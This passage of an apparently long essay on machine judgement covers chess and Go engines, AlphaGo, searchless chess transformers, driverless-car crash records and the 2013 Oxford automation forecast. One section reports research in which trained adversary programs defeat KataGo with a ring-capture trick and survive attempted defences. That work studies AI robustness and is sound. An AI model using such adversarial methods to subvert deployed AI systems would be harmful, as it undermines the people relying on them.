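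Faster hardware makes a program stronger even if its code stays the same. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Hippke put the gain at about 70 points per doubling of speed in the range where programs usually operate. That is about 230 points for a tenfold increase, very close to the regression's 242. But he put the gain at 300 points per doubling on very slow machines and only 30 after about ten further doublings, so an unchanged program would gain less and less from each doubling. The historical record is much closer to a straight line, probably because programmers kept finding methods that used the new machines better. Some of the slowdown comes from the game itself. At the 2022 championships the three best programs drew every game against each other, and a program cannot gain much by searching deeper if its opponents no longer make losing mistakes.

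Christiano split progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers and software better adapted to bigger computers. He proposed two matches to tell them apart. One would measure how little compute a new program needed to beat an old one on the old program's hardware. The other would measure how much compute the old program needed to compete on the new program's hardware. The second number should be larger, because it also reflects the new program's adaptation to a machine the old program wasn't designed for. Hippke's results fit this account. The overhang shrank on the slowest machines, where no method could do much, and Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a large neural network, lost more strength on slow hardware than Stockfish 8 did.

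Progress after 1997 is harder to explain by hardware alone. Most championship entrants switched to laptops because chess programmers wanted to sell software that customers could run. With better algorithms, their programs soon passed Deep Blue's rating without needing its hardware. A strong grandmaster appears to have last beaten a top program in a serious game in 2005.

### AlphaGo and learned evaluation

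The approach that beat Kasparov failed at Go. Players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory, and they capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. After one move by each side, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Go positions are also harder to evaluate, because every stone is worth the same and a program can learn little about who is winning by counting them. Strong players often said they relied on intuition or a sense of good shape, the sort of expertise that Dreyfus thought nobody could write down as rules. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a computer a hundred years to beat people at Go.

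A new search method in 2006, Monte Carlo tree search, brought programs up to the level of a good amateur on a small board. The basic version estimates a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins, which avoids the need for a written evaluation. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks to this search. Its designers described four steps in Nature in 2016:

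1. They trained a *policy network*, which takes a position and assigns a probability to each possible move. It learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong players, adjusting its internal numbers to predict the move that the player had chosen. It eventually predicted 57 per cent of moves correctly.
2. They had this network play against earlier versions of itself and reinforced the choices that led to wins. The new version beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.
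3. They used self-play to produce another 30 million positions, each from a separate game, and trained a *value network* to predict the winner from the position alone.
4. In a match, AlphaGo searched with both kinds of network. The policy network suggested moves worth exploring. The value network and quick simulated games estimated the positions that those moves led to, and the program averaged the estimates back up the tree. It explored moves with good averages more often, and finally played the one it had explored most.

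AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue used against Kasparov. Yet its designers said that against Fan it had evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue. AlphaGo used far more of its computing than Deep Blue did to choose which moves to consider and to judge how good each position was.

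AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started by playing at random and learned without any human games. A single network produced both move probabilities and an estimate of who would win. For each move, the program ran a search guided by the network, and the search usually chose better moves than the network's first guesses. DeepMind trained the network to match the search's choices and predict who had won the game. The improved network made the next searches stronger, which produced better moves to learn from.

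After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It played on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, whereas the earlier version had used 48. DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days and rated it with and without search. It scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played its first choice. The lower score was only slightly below the 3,144 of the complete program that had beaten Fan Hui. Although search added more than 2,000 points, a machine could get much of what Go players called intuition from compute used in training.

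The amount of training needed depends heavily on the method. KataGo, a later program that anyone can download, learns through a similar loop. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), KataGo's refinements made training several orders of magnitude more efficient than in ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that had beaten top professionals. Even so, KataGo's developers trained it for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor.

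### Strong chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how far evaluation alone could go in chess. The researchers took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. This produced about 15 billion estimates and would have taken one copy of Stockfish 24 years. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict the estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move once and the program picks the best, without explicitly considering the opponent's replies.

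The largest network had 270 million parameters and earned a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. Memorization cannot explain this rating, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. Against other programs on the same site, the network was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively.

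The network also had trouble finishing games, because it could rate several moves as completely winning and might switch between plans without ever delivering checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move in some of these positions. They also added a check for moves that would repeat a position for the third time, because the network's input did not include the earlier moves of the game.

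The team's own tournament between programs gives a fairer comparison. Its ratings are comparable with one another but not with those of human players:

| Program | Evaluation network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 270-million transformer | 2299 | not tested |
| AlphaZero, the chess version of AlphaGo Zero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, at the speed used for training | not tested | 2711 |

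Search added more than 400 points to both programs that the team tested with and without it. The transformer fell about 400 points short of the Stockfish that had annotated its training positions, and its "searchless" skill came from an enormous amount of search that Stockfish had done in advance. Still, the transformer did not have to search during the game, and it could apply what it had learned to positions that Stockfish had never annotated.

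Within this one method, the team's networks of 9, 136 and 270 million parameters scored 2025, 2259 and 2299. This is a fairly clean case of more compute improving evaluation, although the last doubling added only 40 points. Design mattered as well. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes a transformer adapted to chess. Ruoss and colleagues report that versions of it about as large as their own network played better with fewer operations. In one position, Monroe's network found the only move that drew and recognised the result as a fortress, a defence that the stronger side cannot break. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a later Leela network also plays at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone, though the direct test against a person was only five wins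 over one player rated above 2100.

### Move 37

In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players had long taught that such a move gave away too much territory so early in the game, and commentators at first wondered whether it was a mistake. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before answering, and he lost the game. DeepMind's researchers checked the program's calculations and found that the policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. Lee later said the move had persuaded him that AlphaGo was creative.

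AlphaGo's move could reasonably be called creative. People usually call an idea creative when it is both new and good, and AlphaGo had not copied the move from the games it studied. Its initial estimate, learned largely from human play, gave the move a very low probability. AlphaGo chose it anyway because its search rated the resulting positions highly. Professionals later adopted similar moves, which is better evidence of the move's quality than the result of one game.

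The one-in-10,000 figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it measures how unusual a move is, and terrible moves are unusual too. In the fourth game Lee played a brilliant move, move 78, which AlphaGo also rated at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo then played a string of bad moves that no professional would have chosen, and lost. The evidence is also weaker because spectators picked out move 37 afterwards from hundreds of moves in the match.

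A stronger objection is that AlphaGo did not have to decide what would count as a good move, because the rules of Go define a win and its designers had set it to maximise its chance of winning. An architect or novelist often has to decide what a building or book should achieve while making it. Move 37 shows that search and learned evaluation can produce original solutions to a well-defined problem, but it gives us no reason to expect originality when the problem is vague.

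### Beating a superhuman program

Wang and colleagues set out to find situations that KataGo handled badly. They trained a second program, called an adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond to a position, but could not inspect the network's internal numbers. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

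The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, which was playing at a level well above the best human players. The adversary was otherwise a terrible Go player and lost to amateurs. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent. A human player would have seen the danger in time, but KataGo's estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the stones.

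More search helped KataGo but did not solve the problem. When it examined 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time, without help from a computer. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the same strategy against several leading Go programs.

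KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions where the trick was already under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that this stopped the original adversary completely. But after further training, which used 8 per cent as much compute as the defence, the adversary won 92 per cent of its games with a slight variation on the trick. A strengthened KataGo from May 2024, examining about 65,000 positions per move, still lost 56 per cent of its games to a new adversary. The researchers also found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

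Tseng and colleagues then tried two defences of their own. In the first, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one, trained with less than 5 per cent as much compute, won 81 per cent of games against it at a moderate level of search. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the old design had caused the blind spot. The new program reached professional level but lost to the same kind of attack.

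This is quite close to what we would expect on Smith's view. KataGo assessed the board badly wrong, nothing in the program flagged the assessment as doubtful, and each repair left room for a similar failure. But the comparison has limits. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years without discovering the weakness, so it hardly ever matters in ordinary play. Extra search and training on the trick also made the program harder to exploit, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more such training might eventually make an attack impractical.

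Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the blind spot. A program that practises only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, which will never set the trap, so a million more games may teach it nothing about rings of stones. If this is right, more compute will help much less than changing how the program trains, such as by having it practise against a wide variety of opponents.

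## Driverless cars and trucks

A driverless car has to work out from its sensors what is in the street and then guess what the people there are about to do, whereas a chess or Go program receives a complete and accurate description of the board. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

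Moravec's main explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined those skills until people use them without effort. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, so people do it slowly and badly, and machines can match them at it more easily.

He also tried to work out how much computing perception requires. In a 1998 essay, he estimated that the human retina detects edges and movements about ten million times a second. A robot vision program needed around 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second. Because the brain is roughly 100,000 times as heavy as the retina, he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions per second.

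The two explanations suggest different forecasts. If perception mainly needs compute, faster hardware should eventually make it possible. If evolution also found unusually good methods, engineers must find equivalents or compensate with more compute and data. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) thinks that methods are now the bottleneck. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 10²⁴ over the first 30 years of life, and notes that the largest AI training runs passed that total around 2023. He therefore expects machines to match people at scientific reasoning before they do at perception and movement. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox can support such predictions, and regards it as a statement about which problems AI researchers choose to work on.

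### A left turn, three races and some promises

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers would find hard. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that would reproduce a driver's behaviour in a left turn across oncoming traffic, because the driver takes in so much at once. They were arguing about written rules and did not consider a program that learned to drive from examples.

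That same year DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, held the first of three races for driverless vehicles.

| Race | Course | Finalists | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | about 7 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | just under 7 hours |
| November 2007 | about 60 miles of streets on a closed air base | 11 | 6 | just over 4 hours |

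Processors improved far too little in the 19 months between the first two races to explain the difference. The teams had better software and did much more testing. Stanford's winning car in 2005, Stanley, measured the ground just ahead with lasers. It used the patches the lasers found flat to learn what safe ground looked like on camera, then looked for similar ground further away, which let it drive faster. This is fairly good evidence that perception improved while computing power stayed nearly fixed, although a desert track has few people whose intentions a car must judge. The 2007 race added other traffic and California's traffic rules.

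Companies then made promises they could not keep. In September 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said that ordinary people would experience driverless cars within five years. Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing services by 2021, but it closed its driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car. Forecasts that truck drivers would soon lose their jobs, including a well-known one from Oxford in 2013, were also too early.

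### How a driverless car chooses what to do

A car like Waymo's repeats three steps many times a second. The first is sensing. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, show what is around the car. Neural networks label the objects as cars, cyclists, traffic cones and so on, and the software works out the car's exact position by comparing the sensor data with a detailed map.

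In the next stage, prediction, another network estimates several possible movements for each nearby road user over the next few seconds, and the probability of each. In the final stage, planning, the software scores possible paths for the car on the risk of a collision, broken traffic rules, discomfort and delay. The car follows the best path until the software recalculates a fraction of a second later.

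Invented numbers can illustrate Levy and Murnane's left turn. An oncoming car is 60 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second, so it will arrive in 4 seconds, but the driverless car needs 5 to get across. The prediction network gives an 80 per cent chance that the other driver is about to turn off the road, which would leave the way clear. A sensible planner still waits, because a one-in-five chance of a crash is far worse than a short delay. In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, the network supplies the probabilities, while engineers determine how much worse a crash is than a delay, either directly or through the examples of good driving they choose for training.

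The same scheme covers a good deal of what people call judgement on the road. Judging whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out is largely prediction, which a car can learn from many earlier pedestrians. A police officer waving traffic through a red light is harder to handle, because the car has to recognise both the gesture and who is making it. An officer, unlike a passer-by, may overrule a traffic light. In the hardest cases, which nobody prepared for, somebody has to decide which rule matters less, for example when a fallen tree blocks the street and the only way past is over the pavement.

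### The crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is the most recent peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. The researchers work for Waymo, and the study covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study's main results include 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections than with human drivers.

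Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. To estimate how often people would have crashed, its researchers divide the crashes in police records by the miles people drove in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, and raise the number of injury crashes because drivers do not report about 32 per cent of them. They estimate 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for people, compared with 0.67 for Waymo, which is 82 per cent lower. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the difference would be about 74 per cent.

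| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Independent researchers have reached similar conclusions. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) wrote *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Companies must report even tiny scrapes to the federal government, so the researchers read a description of each incident and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended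 only 40 per cent less often. This probably explains why rear-end crashes have fallen least in Waymo's own figures.

According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than people's in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Overall, its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower than people's, almost the same reduction as Waymo's own estimate.

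One objection to these comparisons is that the average human driver may be tired or drunk, or have an old car. Insurance data partly address the point about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars. None of these studies shows that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person.

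Driverless cars often travel empty, which also lowers their injury figures. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 14 per cent of driverless crashes with nobody in the car injured someone, compared with 44 per cent of those with a passenger. Waymo has still driven too few miles for anyone to conclude much about deaths, since human driving in the United States results in only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

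Levy and Murnane's left turn now looks like much less of an obstacle. Jang used a language model to sort crash reports by type, and found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. The result depends on the model's sorting, and one of Jang's checks, an estimate made without the model, did not confirm it. But Waymo's low rate of intersection crashes is consistent with it. Neither figure accounts for how many left turns the cars made, and route-planning software can avoid a difficult turn by sending the car round the block.

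### Scale in late 2026

Waymo's driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and about 39 million in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. By September 2026 the company was serving 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it began adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five places (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September. The cars drove nearly half of their miles there without a passenger.

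Driverless trucks are at a much earlier stage. Aurora, an American company, started a commercial service between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. Jacobs reports in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* that its trucks later began covering the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix in about 15 hours, without the rest breaks that the law requires of human drivers. At that point Aurora had 30 trucks, 10 of which operated without a human driver. It said its safety record was perfect over more than 250,000 driverless miles, but that is a short distance by the standards of crash statistics. Many of its trucks still carried a human observer because truck makers required one, and Aurora planned to introduce trucks without observers later in 2026.

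### When the cars got it wrong

The worst failure came from Cruise, a company that General Motors owned. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over out of traffic, its usual procedure after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

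Pulling over after a minor crash is normally sensible, but almost any human driver who had just hit someone would have stopped and checked where she was before moving. The car's mistake is very close to Smith's leaping coffee cup, because the car acted on a mistaken picture of what had happened without checking it. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

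Waymo's trouble with school buses is weaker evidence about judgement. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. In late 2025 federal regulators began investigating after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove round a stopped bus, and the school district in Austin counted 19 such incidents by early December. Waymo recalled its software that month. The rule is clear, so the cars had failed either to recognise when it applied or to apply it. But the district said that several of the incidents happened after Waymo had changed the software, which suggests that engineers find even a well-defined failure hard to fix.

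On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the street and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop and had passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff could not keep up. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about large power cuts so that they would proceed more decisively.

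It is harder to say whether a Waymo car failed when it hit a nine-year-old child near a school in California in January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle, that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to less than 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. That is a good defence of the car's reaction speed, but a careful parent might have noticed the school and the parked cars and already been driving more slowly.

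### Making the task need less judgement

Part of the progress since 2004 has come from choosing where and when the cars drive. Waymo's system is classed as Level 4, meaning it does all the driving without supervision, but only under stated conditions. Level 5, which would work in all conditions, does not exist. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars keep to urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The maps show where the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights are, so the car has less to work out as it drives.

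The cities in Waymo's safety record get almost no snow, and its cars did not carry the public on freeways until November 2025. The company can also suspend service when conditions are bad enough. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo had suspended its Atlanta service because its cars could not handle floods. Aurora has relaxed its restrictions gradually. Its first software release covered daytime driving between Dallas and Houston, and later ones added night driving and longer routes to the west. Kodiak, a rival, has also put highways first, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). Highways have no left turns across traffic and normally no pedestrians.

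When a car meets a situation it cannot resolve, it contacts a person. Waymo's remote staff view the car's camera feeds and answer questions, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggest a path. The software still controls the steering and brakes and can reject the suggestion. The employee supplies judgement that the engineers could not build into the car beforehand.

Outsiders know little about how often this happens. Cruise said in November 2023 that its cars requested help every four or five miles and received it for 2 to 4 per cent of their driving time. It had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo told the American senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If the whole fleet were on the road, the average car could receive an assistant's full attention for at most about 2 per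 cent of the time. The true share must be lower, since assistants also wait between requests, but the staffing figure does not show how many requests there are. Teoh and colleagues note that the federal crash reports do not distinguish a remote employee who was driving the car from one who was only advising it.

The power cut exposed a weakness of this arrangement. One person can look after 43 cars if the cars need help at different times. A power cut, flood or earthquake causes the same problem for many cars at once, when clear streets matter most.

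### Better judgement or an easier task?

Restrictions alone cannot explain Waymo's record, because a system restricted to stated conditions can still drive very badly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, a free Level 4 driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average person.

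Waymo also runs its cars on streets that, unlike a train track, have not been cleared of cyclists, drunks and double-parked vans. An earlier study by Kusano's team found an 80 per cent reduction in injury crashes over the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles. After 271 million miles in more places, the reduction was 82 per cent. The team improved its human baseline in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but expanding the service does not seem to have led to a higher crash rate. The cars have become better at handling varied traffic.

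Some direct evidence suggests that compute contributed. In a 2025 technical report, Waymo researchers trained networks of different sizes on up to 500,000 hours of driving to predict how road users would move and to plan the car's own path. Errors fell steadily as training compute rose, much as they do in language models, and larger networks also drove better in simulation. Because the method stayed the same while the compute grew, this comparison is the clearest evidence against separating judgement from hardware. But it covers the part of judgement closest to prediction, since the networks were learning what people on the road usually do.

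Driverless vehicles have improved less visibly at deciding what to do when the usual response is wrong. Engineers decided in advance how to weigh delay against risk, and remote staff handle many of the cases the engineers did not foresee. Cruise's car met a case that neither group had covered. A low crash rate can hide this weakness, because a car that blocks a fire engine while it waits for help has not crashed.

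The best test would be how often a car needs a person's help per thousand miles as the service spreads to new cities and worse weather. If that rate kept falling while conditions became harder, the cars would be taking over judgements that people now make for them. If it stayed level, driverless taxis could still spread, but the companies would have to keep hiring assistants as they added cars. Waymo's cars will face far more snow in Denver, where the service opened to the public in September 2026, than in the cities covered by its safety record.

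## The 2013 Oxford forecast that creative and social work would resist automation

The best-known forecast that truck drivers would soon lose their jobs came from two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They also made a prediction that got less attention, that work needing creativity or social skill would stay with people for at least another decade or two, even as computing became cheaper. This makes their forecast a good test of whether automation can spread without advances in machine judgement.

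### The model they revised

Economists at the time mostly relied on a model that David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had published in 2003. It divided tasks into manual and cognitive, and into routine and non-routine. A task was routine if a programmer could write explicit rules for it, as with bookkeeping or repetitive assembly work. In the model, computers replaced people at routine tasks and made them more productive at non-routine cognitive ones. Its examples of non-routine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque.

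By 2013 software could read handwriting and Google was testing driverless cars, so Frey and Osborne thought the model drew the line in the wrong place. They argued that machines could already learn almost any task for which somebody had collected enough data, except where one of a few engineering "bottlenecks" stood in the way. They wrote this as

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β

where Q is output, L_S is labour on tasks that computers can do, C is computer capital, L_NS is labour on tasks behind the bottlenecks, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the second kind of labour matters.

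Suppose β is ½ and 50 people do each kind of work (the numbers are invented). Output is 50. Adding computers that can do the work of 150 people raises it to √(200 × 50) = 100. One more person on the tasks behind the bottlenecks used to add 0.5 to output and now adds 1, while one more person on the other tasks now adds only 0.25. Workers therefore have a reason to move to the tasks behind the bottlenecks.

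The equation assumes that hardware can grow separately from the range of work machines can do. Cheaper hardware increases computer capital (C), but no amount of C can do any of the work in non-susceptible labour (L_NS) without a separate engineering advance.

### Three bottlenecks

The first bottleneck was perception and manipulation. Robots had trouble picking out objects in a cluttered room, handling irregular shapes and recovering after dropping something. Engineers could sometimes avoid the problem by changing the surroundings. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could keep track of their location.

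Frey and Osborne's second bottleneck to automation was creative intelligence. They thought a program could produce novelty fairly easily, but that it was hard to state what people value clearly enough to put it into code, especially since values differ between cultures and change over time. Stating what people value is close to what Agrawal and colleagues call judgement, which is working out the payoffs of different actions.

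The third was social intelligence, which covers negotiation, persuasion and care. Computers could not reliably recognise emotions in real time, let alone respond well to them. Even in typed conversation, no program had convinced the judges of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest, that it was human. Frey and Osborne blamed computers' lack of the common-sense knowledge that people find hard to articulate. Cyc's staff had by then spent almost thirty years trying to write that knowledge down.

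To measure the bottlenecks, they chose nine variables from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations:

| Bottleneck | Variables |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

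Most of these have a scale for how much skill a job demands. On the scale for manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates as fast as possible is in the middle, and open-heart surgery is high.

### From 70 labels to 47 per cent

The calculation had five steps:

1. Frey and Osborne picked 70 occupations that they felt most confident about. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the O\*NET description of each and asked whether the best available equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They labelled an occupation 1 if it could and 0 if it could not. Thirty-seven occupations got a 1.
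2. They represented every occupation by its values on the nine variables.
3. They trained a program called a classifier to predict the labels from those values.
4. They used the classifier to estimate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations for which they had data.
5. They classed every occupation with a probability above 0.7 as high risk and added up the people who worked in them.

The classifier, a Gaussian process, gives each occupation a hidden score f and assumes that occupations with similar values for the variables have similar scores. It converts the score into a probability as 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so a score of 0 means 50 per cent. Unlike a simpler model that gives each variable a fixed weight, it allows for combinations of variables. For example, originality might matter only in jobs that need little dexterity.

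To test the classifier, they hid half of the 70 labels, trained it on the rest and checked its predictions, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given one job labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the classifier ranked the first as more automatable about 89 per cent of the time. The simpler model did so 83 per cent of the time.

The experts gave waiters a 0, for example, presumably because serving people seemed to require social skill. But on the nine variables, waiters resembled occupations labelled 1, and the classifier gave them a probability of 0.94, which corresponds to a score of about 2.75. Any probability above 0.7 counted as high risk, so every waiter in the United States went into that group. The same procedure put about 65 million of the study's 138 million jobs in the high-risk group, which is the famous 47 per cent. Another 19 per cent of jobs were at medium risk and 33 per cent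 at low risk.

Frey and Osborne regarded such disagreements as a strength, because the classifier could correct mistakes in the labels. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) said the classifier had been "proven right" about waiters by the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain that had none. Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019. Even if the chain had thrived, it would have shown only that some restaurants can manage without waiters.

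### Can we trust the labels?

The 89 per cent shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but experts who were consistently wrong would have scored just as well. Nobody could check the labels against actual automation, because machines hadn't taken over most of the 70 occupations.

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, thought the experts knew too little about many of the jobs. The experts had labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, for example, although the O\*NET description includes interpreting records to give advice. The experts were also told to assume that the necessary data existed. Of 13 non-routine cognitive occupations they labelled automatable, 12 required at least an average amount of information gathering, so the experts may have overlooked part of the work. Coelli and Borland added that Frey and Osborne had chosen their nine variables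 from 246 without explaining in detail why they left out others, such as writing or complex problem-solving.

The example of accountants now supports Frey and Osborne more than it did in 2019. Coelli and Borland could say then that interpretation was usually regarded as beyond AI, but language models now regularly interpret documents. Their statistical test is stronger evidence against the forecast. They tested whether the 2013 probabilities helped to explain which American occupations grew or shrank between 2013 and 2018, and found that the probabilities added nothing once they accounted for whether an occupation was routine. Five years is a short time to test a forecast about a decade or two, and these five ended before language models became widely useful, but over that period the older model based on routine work did just as well as the one meant to replace it.

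Osborne and Frey's main reply was that their study "wasn't even a prediction". It estimated which jobs machines could do in principle and left out wages, regulation and public resistance, which all affect how quickly employers adopt a technology. They stated these limits clearly in the 2013 paper, but they also suggested that high-risk jobs could disappear "perhaps over the next decade or two" and wrote that legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated". Frey later told the New Statesman he was confident that the study was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". It is fair to judge those statements as predictions, but not to treat the 47 per cent as a forecast of unemployment.

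Newer studies often use a language model instead of experts to rate occupations. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the economist Michelle Yin and her co-authors found that one model can rate an occupation as highly vulnerable while another rates it as much less so. These labels are much cheaper to collect, but they are still a matter of opinion.

### Whole jobs or single tasks?

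The other main criticism was that machines automate tasks, while Frey and Osborne counted whole occupations. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, used survey data on what individual workers do. IZA World of Labor's *Robots unlikely to replace most human labor, says OECD study* gives their result as 9 per cent of jobs across 21 countries. A later OECD study also allowed for differences between people with the same job title and found 14 per cent.

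Osborne and Frey doubted that such differences could explain such a large gap. They argued that taxi drivers all do much the same work, and that the OECD had not published figures showing how much risk varied within an occupation. They also objected that the 2016 study used workers' sex, age, education and income to predict automation, so that an accountant with a doctorate in sociology would appear safer than one without. Finally, they pointed out that employers reorganise work to suit new machines. Farm labourers' tasks in 1900 varied somewhat with soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor.

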